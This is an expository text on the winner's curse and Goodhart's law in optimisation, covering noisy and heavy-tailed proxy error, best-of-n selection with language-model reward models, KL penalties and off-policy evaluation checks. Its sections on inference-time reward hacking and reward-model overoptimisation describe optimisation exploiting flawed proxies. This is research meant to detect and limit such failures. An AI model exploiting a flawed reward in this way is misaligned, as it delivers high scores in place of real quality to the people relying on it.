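Re-scoring the winner on new records gives an estimate that the search hasn't inflated, but it doesn't improve the winner, and the new estimate may be too noisy to show an improvement. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) accounts for the later test during the search. It looks for policies with the best trade-off between the expected improvement over the old policy and the expected $z$-score, which is that improvement divided by its standard error on the test records.

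With one treatment, the solution has a simple form. Start from each person's probability of treatment under the old policy. Then move it in the direction of the predicted benefit, at a speed proportional to

$$\frac{\text{predicted effect of treatment on that person}}{\text{variance of the estimate of that effect}}$$

and stop when the probability reaches 0 or 1. The policy with the highest expected $z$-score is the one at which the first person reaches a limit. Continuing until everyone has reached a limit gives the policy with the highest expected improvement, and every policy between the two trades confidence for improvement.

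In one of their examples, two people benefit equally from a treatment that the old policy assigned by coin toss. If one person's outcome is ten times noisier than the other's, treating both gives an expected $z$-score of 2.0. Treating the predictable person for certain and the noisy one with a probability of 50.5% gives 10.0, because the noisy person's record then gets a weight close to 1 and adds almost no noise to the comparison with the old policy. But this second policy gives up nearly half of the expected improvement. In a hospital, such a policy would withhold a treatment from about half of the patients with unpredictable outcomes, even though the doctors expect it to help them.

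The theory assumes that everyone's average outcome and its variance are known for each treatment, that the old policy's probabilities are known and never zero, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. In practice, a model fitted to the training records estimates the averages and variances. If that model overstates an effect or understates a variance for a person, the search moves their treatment probability too far, so the method can still select for the model's mistakes. The test remains valid as long as the search doesn't use the treatments and outcomes in the test records, so a policy built on such mistakes should usually fail it.

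## Searching harder: when a better score means a worse result

Ordinary noise inflates the winner's score, but if all the scores are equally noisy, a larger search usually still finds a better candidate. In some problems, however, the winner's true quality eventually falls as the search grows, even though its score keeps rising.

Most work on this problem maximises a reward, so in this section higher is better. A candidate's score is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is its true quality and $\xi$ is the proxy's error. Since $G = M - \xi$, the winner's true quality falls whenever further search adds more to its error than to its score.

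### What a very high score reveals

Suppose quality and error are independent and both standard normal. They play identical roles in the sum, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

A candidate with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3. The score is twice the expected quality, but searching for a higher score still finds better candidates on average.

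This changes if the error has a heavier tail than the quality, meaning that very large errors are much more common than very high quality. Suppose half of all answers to a question are correct (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0). The table shows the chance that an answer is correct, given its score, for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, Laplace (two exponential curves back to back) with a scale of 1, and Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

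| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

To score 100, a wrong answer needs an error of 100 and a correct one needs an error of 99. With normal errors, 100 is vastly less likely than 99, so the answer is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, the larger error is less likely by a factor of $e$, however high the score. With the heavy-tailed errors, the two are almost equally likely, so we learn almost nothing from the score, and the chance that the answer is correct is close to the 50% we started with.

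Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for any bounded reward $R$ with independent error. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. As the score grows, the expected reward approaches

$$m(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,e^{\lambda R}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]}$$

For normal errors, $\lambda$ is infinite and the limit is the best possible reward. For Laplace errors with scale 1, $\lambda = 1$ and the limit is $e/(1+e)$, the 73% in the table. For heavy-tailed errors, $\lambda = 0$ and the limit is the plain average.

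The result depends on how the tail of the error distribution compares with the tail of the quality distribution. If quality and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument still applies and expected quality is still $s/2$. But a very high score usually comes from one extreme term, either quality or error, so about half of the top candidates are superb and the rest are ordinary.

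### Weak, strong and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by the correlation between quality and score among the highest-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* defines some of these terms differently, because it also considers what happens to expected quality.

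| Error | Expected quality at ever higher scores | Name in 2024 | Name in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with normal quality | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Exponential, with bounded quality | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Power law, with a heavier tail than quality | Falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed, and largest for the worst candidates | Falls to the minimum | Strong | Strong |

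The tails of the error distribution also determine how selective one can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give rough limits based on $\rho$, the correlation between score and quality over all candidates. With $\rho = 0.99$ and a long-tailed error, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. With a normal error, their formula gives a limit of about one candidate in 50 billion. A high correlation among ordinary candidates therefore isn't enough to determine how far it is safe to search.

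### When the error depends on quality

All but the last row of the table assume that error and quality are independent, which is often unrealistic. If they are jointly normal, with variances $a$ for quality and $b$ for error and covariance $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = s] = \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,s$$

The 2025 paper assumes $a > b$, which guarantees that $a + c$ is positive, so expected quality rises with the score whatever the covariance. Without this assumption, expected quality can fall as the score rises. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of score lowers expected quality by 0.25. But such a proxy tends to rank candidates backwards from the start, so a modest sample of true outcomes would reveal the problem.

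A faulty proxy is harder to detect if it works well on ordinary candidates but makes larger errors on bad ones. In the earlier example of correct and wrong answers, suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. An answer with a score of 1 is then correct 69% of the time, but this drops to 45% at a score of 3 and 14% at a score of 4. The highest-scoring answers are usually wrong, even though neither kind of error has a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors, extreme scores indicate whichever level of quality has the noisiest scores. In their simulations, this made a large search do worse than picking at random. One of the failing proxies had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

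When error depends on quality, a lighter-tailed error can also do more damage than a heavier-tailed one, the reverse of the usual effect. In one example from the 2025 paper, quality is never negative and averages 1, and the worst candidates tend to get the largest errors. Among candidates with scores above $m$, expected quality falls roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ here means a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and $m = 10$, expected quality is about 0.01 for $b = 3$ and 0.0001 for $b = 5$. Quality is lower with the lighter tail because a huge error then occurs only when quality is extremely low.

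### Reward models and best-of-n

Much of the evidence comes from language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict these preferences. They then use the reward model's scores in place of human judgement, either to train a language model or to choose among its answers.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effects of optimising such a score too far. They used a "gold standard" reward function in place of human judgement and trained reward models to imitate it. According to the summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the language model's gold-standard reward rose at first and then fell. The fall was milder when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

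Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small simulated decision problems, such as finding a path across a grid. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped. This share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. But the experiments show that the pattern can occur without a neural network or a noisy score.

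The simplest way to search with a reward model is best-of-$n$. The language model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The mathematics is simple because only the order of the scores matters. Let $u$ be an answer's position in the score distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward at that position. The winner lies below $u$ only if all $n$ answers do, which has probability $u^n$. The expected true reward of the winner is therefore

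$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time.

A flaw in that top 1% can barely change an average. Suppose $Q(u) = u$, except that every answer in the top 1% is worthless. Then $V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}$.

| Answers per question | True reward without the flaw | True reward with it |
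|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The flaw makes the result worse by 0.01 if we pick an answer at random and by 0.63 if we pick the best-scoring of 100. The best number of answers to choose from here is 9 or 10.

### One turning point, or several

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as search increases. It may therefore rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers best-of-$n$ and related methods in which more search steadily shifts the choice towards higher scores.

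The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose an answer is correct only if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance that the highest-scoring of $n$ answers is correct is then $0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$. As $n$ grows, this chance changes direction twice, rising to 61% for 3 answers, falling to 5% for 45 and then rising to 99% for 5,000.

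Gui and colleagues' version includes the missing condition. They prove that $V(n)$ can't have more turning points than $Q(u)$, so a single peak in $Q$ guarantees at most one peak in $V$. Their proof starts from the gain from one more answer:

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

An extra answer changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best. The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the current best lies below $u$ and the new answer above it. It is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$, so the gain from a hundredth answer depends mainly on whether $Q$ is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

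If $Q$ has a single peak, we can stop as soon as an extra answer no longer helps. Khalaf and colleagues use this in an algorithm that estimates the best $n$ from a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. The algorithm can also tune a softer rule that picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. The choice is nearly random when $\lambda$ is small and approaches best-of-$n$ as $\lambda$ grows.

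They tested these rules on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using an established reward model's scores as the true reward. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning found a setting near the peak. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy and picked an answer at random. Since both rewards came from trained models, the experiment doesn't show how often people's judgements would follow this pattern.

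### Reading the top of the score distribution

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues proposed checking the top of the score distribution before choosing $n$. Their measure, tail calibration, is the average true reward among the highest-scoring answers minus the average among all answers. A negative value means that the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than random ones. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the measure as long as their order stays the same.

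They applied the check to a public collection with 32 answers to each question, covering five kinds of task and scored by 13 reward models. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them involving Python programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average.

| Reward model, on programming tasks | Best number of answers | Loss in correctness at 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
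| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus showed a clear rise followed by a fall. With the other three, using the reward model at all made the answers worse. For most of the 65 combinations, the check found no problem up to 32 answers.

To test the remedy, Gui and colleagues chose a limit on $n$ using half the data and measured its effect on the other half. In the six bad cases, the limit raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers. A softer selection rule achieved the same gain to within 0.1 points. Ordinary rank accuracy over all the answers predicted where a limit would help about as well as tail calibration did, but tail calibration also indicates which values of $n$ are at risk.

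The shape of the scores alone was a poor guide to where a limit would help. A measure of how widely the top scores spread out did worse than chance at predicting this. A long tail of scores may come from excellent answers or from large errors, and telling them apart requires knowing which answers are correct.

A search that works with 32 answers may also fail with 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until the number of answers searched, $n$, approaches $1/\delta$. In their simulation with errors from a $t$ distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at 512 answers, although the theory guarantees that it eventually falls back to the average.

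### Staying close to the starting model

Developers who train a model on a proxy reward often penalise it for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $Q(x)$ now denotes the starting model's probability of giving answer $x$, and $P(x)$ the new model's, then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Training maximises the average proxy reward minus $\beta D$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model stays accurate near the answers it learned from.

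Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on the tail of the error. If the proxy reward has a light tail under the starting model, a small distance allows only a small increase in its average. For a standard normal reward, raising the average by $\delta$ requires a distance of at least $\delta^2/2$, so a distance of 0.0017 allows an increase of at most 0.06.

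With a heavy tail, the same distance allows a very large increase in average proxy reward. Suppose the starting model's chance of giving an answer with a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Rewards above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A new model could give such answers once in 10,000 and otherwise behave as before. These answers average two million each, so the average proxy reward rises by about 200, but the new model's distance from the starting model is only about 0.0017. If the huge rewards are errors, the true quality has hardly changed, since 9,999 out of 10,000 answers come from the same distribution as before.

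Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist for any heavy-tailed reward, however small the permitted distance. They don't show that training would find one, and they think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the distance. Capping the reward would rule out this failure. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best penalised model grow without limit.

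They then examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, but the result for Starling on random text was ambiguous. They also used an optimiser to search for text that Starling scores too highly. If a model produced the optimiser's best text 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a distance of about 13.

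Light-tailed error is reassuring only if it is also independent of quality, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Starling-7B, apparently the same reward model they studied, is among those that gave higher scores to wrong programs in Gui and colleagues' data. Its scores can have a light tail and still be highest for bad answers.

### Candidates unlike the data

A proxy fitted to one set of candidates can become misleading when the search moves to another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Janus* using green fluorescent protein, because other researchers had already measured the brightness of many of its variants. They fitted a proxy to variants close to the natural protein, then used it unchanged to guide a wider search. As the search moved away from those variants, the proxy's score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

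Janus, their proposed remedy, updates the evaluator during the search. A language model writes both the candidate programs and small programs that predict how well the candidates will do. Janus sends the most promising candidates for a real evaluation, such as a detailed simulation, along with some that look uncertain or unusual. It uses the results to recalibrate the predictors and choose which to use for each type of candidate. A candidate must pass a real evaluation before it can become a parent of later ones, so the search never builds on a proxy score alone. Janus also sends some candidates to the real evaluator without ranking them, in case all the predictors share a blind spot.

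Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five design tasks, with three runs each. They compared it with a search that used no proxy and counted the real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of that search's final improvement.

| Task | No proxy | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Optical component | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 |
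| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

Updating the proxy helped in the two tasks where Liu and colleagues tested it. Without new predictors, the final improvement fell by 13% in the network task and 34% in the optical one. Choosing predictors by how well they ranked all candidates, instead of mainly by how well they identified the best ones, reduced the improvement by 38% in the optical task. A standard statistical surrogate, fitted to the programs that had received real evaluations, did worse than no proxy in four of the five tasks. The study shows that an updated proxy can save evaluations, but Liu and colleagues did not run Janus on the protein, so it doesn't show that updating would have prevented that failure.

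A fixed test can fail in the same way even without a heavy tail. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), language-model agents wrote programs that find motifs, the short DNA patterns to which certain proteins bind. The agents improved their programs against a proxy test built from 15 synthetic cases. Smith then scored the programs on 53 real cases, using a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. In one run, the real score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the proxy score rose to its maximum of about 1.

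Three existing program-search systems showed the same pattern. Their final programs had proxy scores near 1 but either scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the real cases or found no motifs. Programs from the middle of the runs did well. The best program in the study scored 0.882 on the real cases and only 0.836 on the proxy. Since the proxy has a ceiling, its errors can't be very large. But near the ceiling, the remaining differences in score seem to have reflected how well a program fitted the synthetic cases.

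Smith also tested whether repeated revision caused the problem. He took two pools of programs that agents had written in a single attempt, drew increasingly large samples from each, and selected the program with the best proxy score. In one pool the selected program's real score fell as the sample grew, and in the other it levelled off. The fall was due to a single faulty program that had the highest proxy score in its pool. The result shows that selection alone can cause the problem, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

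An older example comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the proxy is a learned estimate of a policy's value. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares 256 policies per task, trained with three algorithms. Two encouraged policies to imitate the recorded actions. The third, D4PG, chose whatever actions the value estimate favoured, even when the records contained little evidence about them. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies looked best by their own value estimates but performed worst.

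The researchers then estimated each policy's value again, keeping the policy fixed so it could no longer adapt to errors in the estimate. This greatly reduced the overestimates, but the values for D4PG were still the least accurate. Policies that stayed close to the recorded actions were easier to rank.

### What each limit needs to know

There are four main ways to limit the damage, and each relies on different knowledge.

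| Limit | What one needs to know | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Where true quality peaks, or how far the proxy can differ from the true goal | A flaw beyond the range tested, or a second turning point |
| Penalising distance | That the starting point is acceptable, and how strong the penalty should be | Heavy-tailed errors, or bad candidates near the start |
| Pessimistic scores | How uncertain the proxy is about each candidate | Confident mistakes |
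| Refitting the proxy | True outcomes for candidates that the search has reached | Too few outcomes, or none from the region where the proxy fails |

Early stopping usually requires true outcomes from the top of the score distribution. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for reinforcement learning that provably avoids a fall in true reward. In the problems they study, a policy's total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, so the proxy and the true reward each have a fixed direction of improvement. If we know that the angle between these directions is at most 30°, a step within 60° of the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward, but a step at 70° might. The rule needs no true outcomes during the search, but it does require a credible upper limit on the angle.

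Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers need to limit optimisation on principle. Gui and colleagues' results partly support the premise, since no finite sample can show that a larger search is safe. But they also found usable limits within the range they tested, so the argument is strongest where a system goes far beyond the range in which people can check outcomes.

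Distance penalties can be applied without true outcomes, which is useful when those outcomes are hard to obtain, but choosing the strength of the penalty without them is difficult. In best-of-$n$, the KL distance from the original model is $\log n - 1 + 1/n$, so limiting $n$ also limits the distance. In the example with a worthless top 1%, the best distance is about 1.4 and a distance of 3.6 is worse than no selection, but this difference can't be detected from the scores.

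A pessimistic score, such as the lower confidence limit that Saito and Nomura used, penalises candidates whose estimates are uncertain. It gives little protection when the proxy's estimate is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is small, which is a real danger far from the data. For example, several protein models fitted to the same variants near the natural sequence could make similar predictions about a distant one and all be wrong. Gui and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that applies pessimism to best-of-$n$ so that performance doesn't fall as $n$ grows. They couldn't compare it with their own limit because their data lacked the answer probabilities it requires.

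Refitting is the only one of the four that corrects the proxy, and it requires the most. New true outcomes have to keep arriving from the region the search has reached, because more data from near the starting point would leave the same errors in place. Refitting therefore suits engineering problems in which a real evaluation takes hours or days. If the outcome takes years to appear, the search has to rely on the other three.

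## Checks that use only the observed data

When true outcomes are years away, people still have to decide whether to trust the candidate with the lowest estimated error. Several checks use only the records they already have. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because if the candidate fails one, the rest are unnecessary.

### Re-scoring the winner

Before the search, the team sets some records aside. At the end, it computes the winner's score on them once. If the search never scored a candidate on the records used to fit it, both scores contain the same true error and the same biases, so subtracting one from the other leaves only noise:

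$$\hat{E}_{\text{held-out}}(\hat{c}) - \hat{E}_{\text{search}}(\hat{c}) = \varepsilon_{\text{held-out}}(\hat{c}) - \varepsilon_{\text{search}}(\hat{c})$$

The noise in the held-out estimate averages to zero, so a clear rise in the measured error indicates that the winner was partly lucky. In the earlier example of 1,000 classifiers that are all wrong 20% of the time, the winner's measured error would rise from 14% to about 20% on 400 new cases, give or take 2 points.

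A winning candidate with a badly flawed score can pass this check because the biases cancel. The held-out records also become less reliable as a check when they are reused. If the team dislikes the result, tries another candidate and keeps whichever does better on those records, the records have become part of the search.

### Policies evaluated on the records that produced them

Analysts with few records often reuse them and refit only part of the evaluation. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested this on the common problem of ranking people by how much a treatment should help them and treating those at the top until the budget runs out. Li used the same records to learn each rule and to evaluate it with a doubly robust estimate. In all eight settings where Li knew the true value, the estimate exceeded it by 6% to 39%.

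The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the data into folds and predicts each person's outcome with a model fitted to the other folds. When Li did this but left the rule unchanged, the error grew by 16% to 36%.

For example, suppose the old policy had a 25% chance of treating a certain person and did treat them, so their record has a weight of 4. Their expected outcome was 10, but by luck their observed outcome was 14, which is partly why the new rule treats people like them. A cross-fitted model, which is fitted only to other people, predicts 10, so this record contributes $10 + 4 \times (14 - 10) = 26$ to the estimate. A model fitted to this person as well absorbs some of the luck and might predict 12, so the record contributes $12 + 4 \times (14 - 12) = 20$. The cross-fitted model gives the larger contribution because it leaves more of the luck to be multiplied by the weight. Good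 and bad luck would normally cancel across records, but the new rule has selected for good luck.

Relearning the rule in each fold and evaluating it on the people left out cut the error by 58% to 92%. However, this estimates how good rules from this learning procedure tend to be, whereas the company will deploy one particular rule learned from all the data. In the two settings where Li compared them, the fold-by-fold estimate was within about 2% of the deployed rule's true value, while the original estimates were 24% and 7% too high. Seven of the eight settings used the same patient characteristics, so they are closer to one population studied repeatedly than to eight separate populations. In three further data sets, from randomised trials, the original estimate was not noticeably too optimistic.

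### When a fitted model supplies the missing outcomes

Analysts often use a fitted model to predict the outcomes of decisions that nobody took. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers, published over ten years in *Management Science*, that learned a decision policy from data and reported an improvement. All but two used a fitted model to evaluate the policy, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose it.

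One precaution is to evaluate the policy with a second model fitted to separate data. As with congeniality bias, this doesn't remove a mistake that both models make.

Here is a version of one of their examples. The benefit of a drug rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls back to 0 at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data with doses assigned at random, and fits a straight line through zero. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in benefit, so it passes any ordinary test of accuracy. But it predicts more benefit at every higher dose, so the analyst chooses the maximum dose and expects a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is 0. A second line fitted to separate data is identical, so comparing the two predictions does not reveal the mistake.

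A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help, because it needs regularisation, a penalty that keeps its estimates stable. Suppose an agency sends nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A, and that people with more schooling find work more easily in both. The records then contain little evidence on whether schooling helps in both cities or only in B. A common form of regularisation splits the effect of schooling evenly between a general effect and one specific to B. The model then recommends A for people with little schooling and predicts a gain that doesn't exist. A model fitted to new records would split the effect in the same way.

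Bastani and colleagues then simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. They built the simulation so that no assignment could raise overall employment as long as every location was full. Gradient-boosted models, trained on 33,000 refugees and used to place 1,000 more, still predicted gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Two other types of model overstated the gain less, but the ranking of the three types changed with the simulation's settings. Inverse propensity scoring gave estimates that were right on average but too noisy to refute the models' predictions.

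### A second estimator

The next step is to score the finalists with an estimator that relies on different assumptions. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) did this with real refugee records in response to the criticism. The table gives the estimated employment gain, in percentage points, over observed rates of about 34%.

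| Estimator | Original data | 95% interval | Updated data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model alone | 13.2 | none given | 8.4 | none given |
| Inverse propensity | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 to 17.0 |

Bansak and colleagues find no evidence that the fitted model was too optimistic. The inverse propensity estimate doesn't use the model, so its rough agreement with the model's estimate is evidence against the fault in the simulation. This evidence is not strong, because most of the intervals include zero. Across all their variants, the estimates that used the historical assignments ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points.

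All three estimators also assume unconfoundedness. If case officers had acted on something they didn't record, such as a promising contact in a particular city, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Bansak and colleagues defend the assumption partly by citing the agency staff's account of how they made assignments, which is useful evidence because it comes from outside the records.

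Agreement between two estimators is much weaker evidence that an estimate is sound if they share a flaw. Suppose the first estimate has a 50% chance of being seriously flawed, and a second estimator agrees with a sound estimate 95% of the time. If the second estimator's weaknesses are unrelated to the first's, it might agree with a flawed estimate only 5% of the time, and agreement would lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to 5%. If it has the same flaw, it might agree with a flawed estimate 90% of the time, and agreement would lower the chance only to 49%.

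Using one estimator to choose among others raises the same problem. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) repeatedly split the records in two, computing each estimate on one part and an unbiased estimate, the validator, on the other. They keep the estimator with the smallest average squared difference from the validator. If the validator is biased after all, it favours estimators with the same bias, just as a plug-in criterion favours models like its own.

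Disagreement between estimators is more informative, although it doesn't show which one is wrong. When Li replaced the old policy's exact probabilities with estimated ones, the share of settings in which inverse propensity scoring was off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimate barely changed. But with a crude outcome model, the estimate based on the model alone became the worst in one family of simulations. Analysts need to find out which input caused the disagreement before they choose an estimate.

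### Changing the weights and running controls

For a composite score, the team should recompute the ranking under every set of weights and scales it would have defended beforehand, and record which ones change the winner. In the earlier example, A had errors of 1 and 5 and B had errors of 3 and 2. B wins if the first error has less than 60% of the weight, and A wins if it has more. A team that would accept any weight from 40% to 55% can choose B with some confidence, but a range of 50% to 70% leaves no clear winner. When the score has many terms, it is better to draw whole sets of weights at random than to change one weight at a time.

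This check detects a candidate that wins only because of an arbitrary choice of weights, but not a fault shared by all the terms, because a candidate that benefits from such a fault may win under every weighting.

Controls, which are candidates whose quality is already known, can sometimes expose that kind of fault. A useless control, such as a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis, should score near the bottom, and a method that experts trust should clearly beat it. If the two score about the same, the score can't be trusted to rank the real candidates either. A third control, built only to score well, as Islander was for single-cell data, should score below the trusted method.

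As a control suggested by the refugee simulation, an agency could shuffle the employment outcomes in its own records among the people sent to each location, then repeat the whole procedure of fitting, assigning and evaluating. Shuffling preserves each location's employment rate but removes any link between a person's characteristics and where they do well. No assignment that fills the same places can then be expected to raise employment, so a large reported gain must come from the method. A reported gain near zero is less conclusive, because shuffling also removes real patterns that the model might estimate wrongly.

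### How far the winner lies from the data

When an estimate reweights past records, as inverse propensity scoring does, the effective sample size measures how many of them it really depends on:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. Suppose there are 1,000 records, of which 10 have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 100,000, so $n_{\text{eff}} = 1{,}000{,}000/100{,}000 = 10$. The average weight is exactly 1, so the average alone gives no warning. Yet an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 equally weighted records.

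A low effective sample size clearly signals a problem, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable, as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula's defects to the approximations used to derive it. The formula does not depend on the outcome, although the same weights can give a precise estimate of one outcome and a terrible estimate of another. Its result also always lies between 1 and the number of records, even when the estimate's true variance is infinite. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) therefore recommends checking how heavy the tail of the weights is before relying on the effective sample size.

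The formula also fails to detect when the records lack an action that the new policy would often take. Suppose the new policy makes a common offer half of the time and a rare one the other half, and the old policy made the rare offer once in 10,000 visits. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 records contain no rare offer. In that case every weight is about 0.5 and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although the records contain nothing about half of what the new policy would do. The average weight does reveal the problem, because it is about 0.5 instead of 1, so it helps to compute both.

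Li tested whether the effective sample size, as a share of the records, predicts large errors in inverse propensity scoring. It did fairly well across different logs, where it ranked a setting with a large error and one without in the right order 85% of the time. But within a single log, where one would compare the final candidate policies, its rank correlation with the error was only −0.11. It can help a company decide whether a log is good enough to evaluate a policy, but not which of several policies' estimates to trust.

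This check also depends on the old policy's probabilities. When Li replaced them with the overall treatment rate, the order was right only 5% of the time. The nonzero weights were then nearly equal, so the result mostly reflected how many records matched the new policy. Matches were most common where the true probabilities were most extreme, which is where reweighting is least reliable.

Searches without weights can use a more direct distance, such as the number of mutations between a proposed protein and the nearest measured one. A large distance means that the score is an extrapolation, but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

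### The largest disagreement among plausible models

For a classifier that must work on unlabelled cases, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, ask how wrong it could be if the truth were some other reasonably simple rule that fits the labelled data. As before, the source is the labelled population and the target the unlabelled one. Let $\Delta(h, h')$ be the share of target cases on which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree, minus the share of source cases on which they disagree. If $y^*$ is the true labelling, disagreeing with it is the same as being wrong, so

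$$E_{\text{target}}(h) = E_{\text{source}}(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$$

The true labelling $y^*$ is unknown on the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with $h$ as much as possible on the source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. If the critic's $\Delta$ is at least as large as that of $y^*$, replacing $y^*$ with the critic gives an upper bound on the error.

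Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source cases and 28% of target cases. The bound is 5 + 28 − 3 = 30%. With 5,000 held-out cases from each population and 99% confidence, an allowance for sampling error raises it to about 35%.

The critic must be restricted to a limited class of functions. Where the two populations don't overlap, an unrestricted critic could disagree with every prediction, and the bound would usually be too high to be useful. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take the network's internal features or its output scores as inputs. This restriction makes the bound informative, but the bound then depends on the assumption that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the worst of these critics.

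On 11 image collections, the bound based on output scores held in 99% of cases for networks trained in the usual ways. Four methods that estimate the error directly gave values at or above the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. But the bound was off by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the best of the four methods. *ODD* (2025) aims for tighter bounds by choosing a critic that agrees more with the classifier where the populations overlap.

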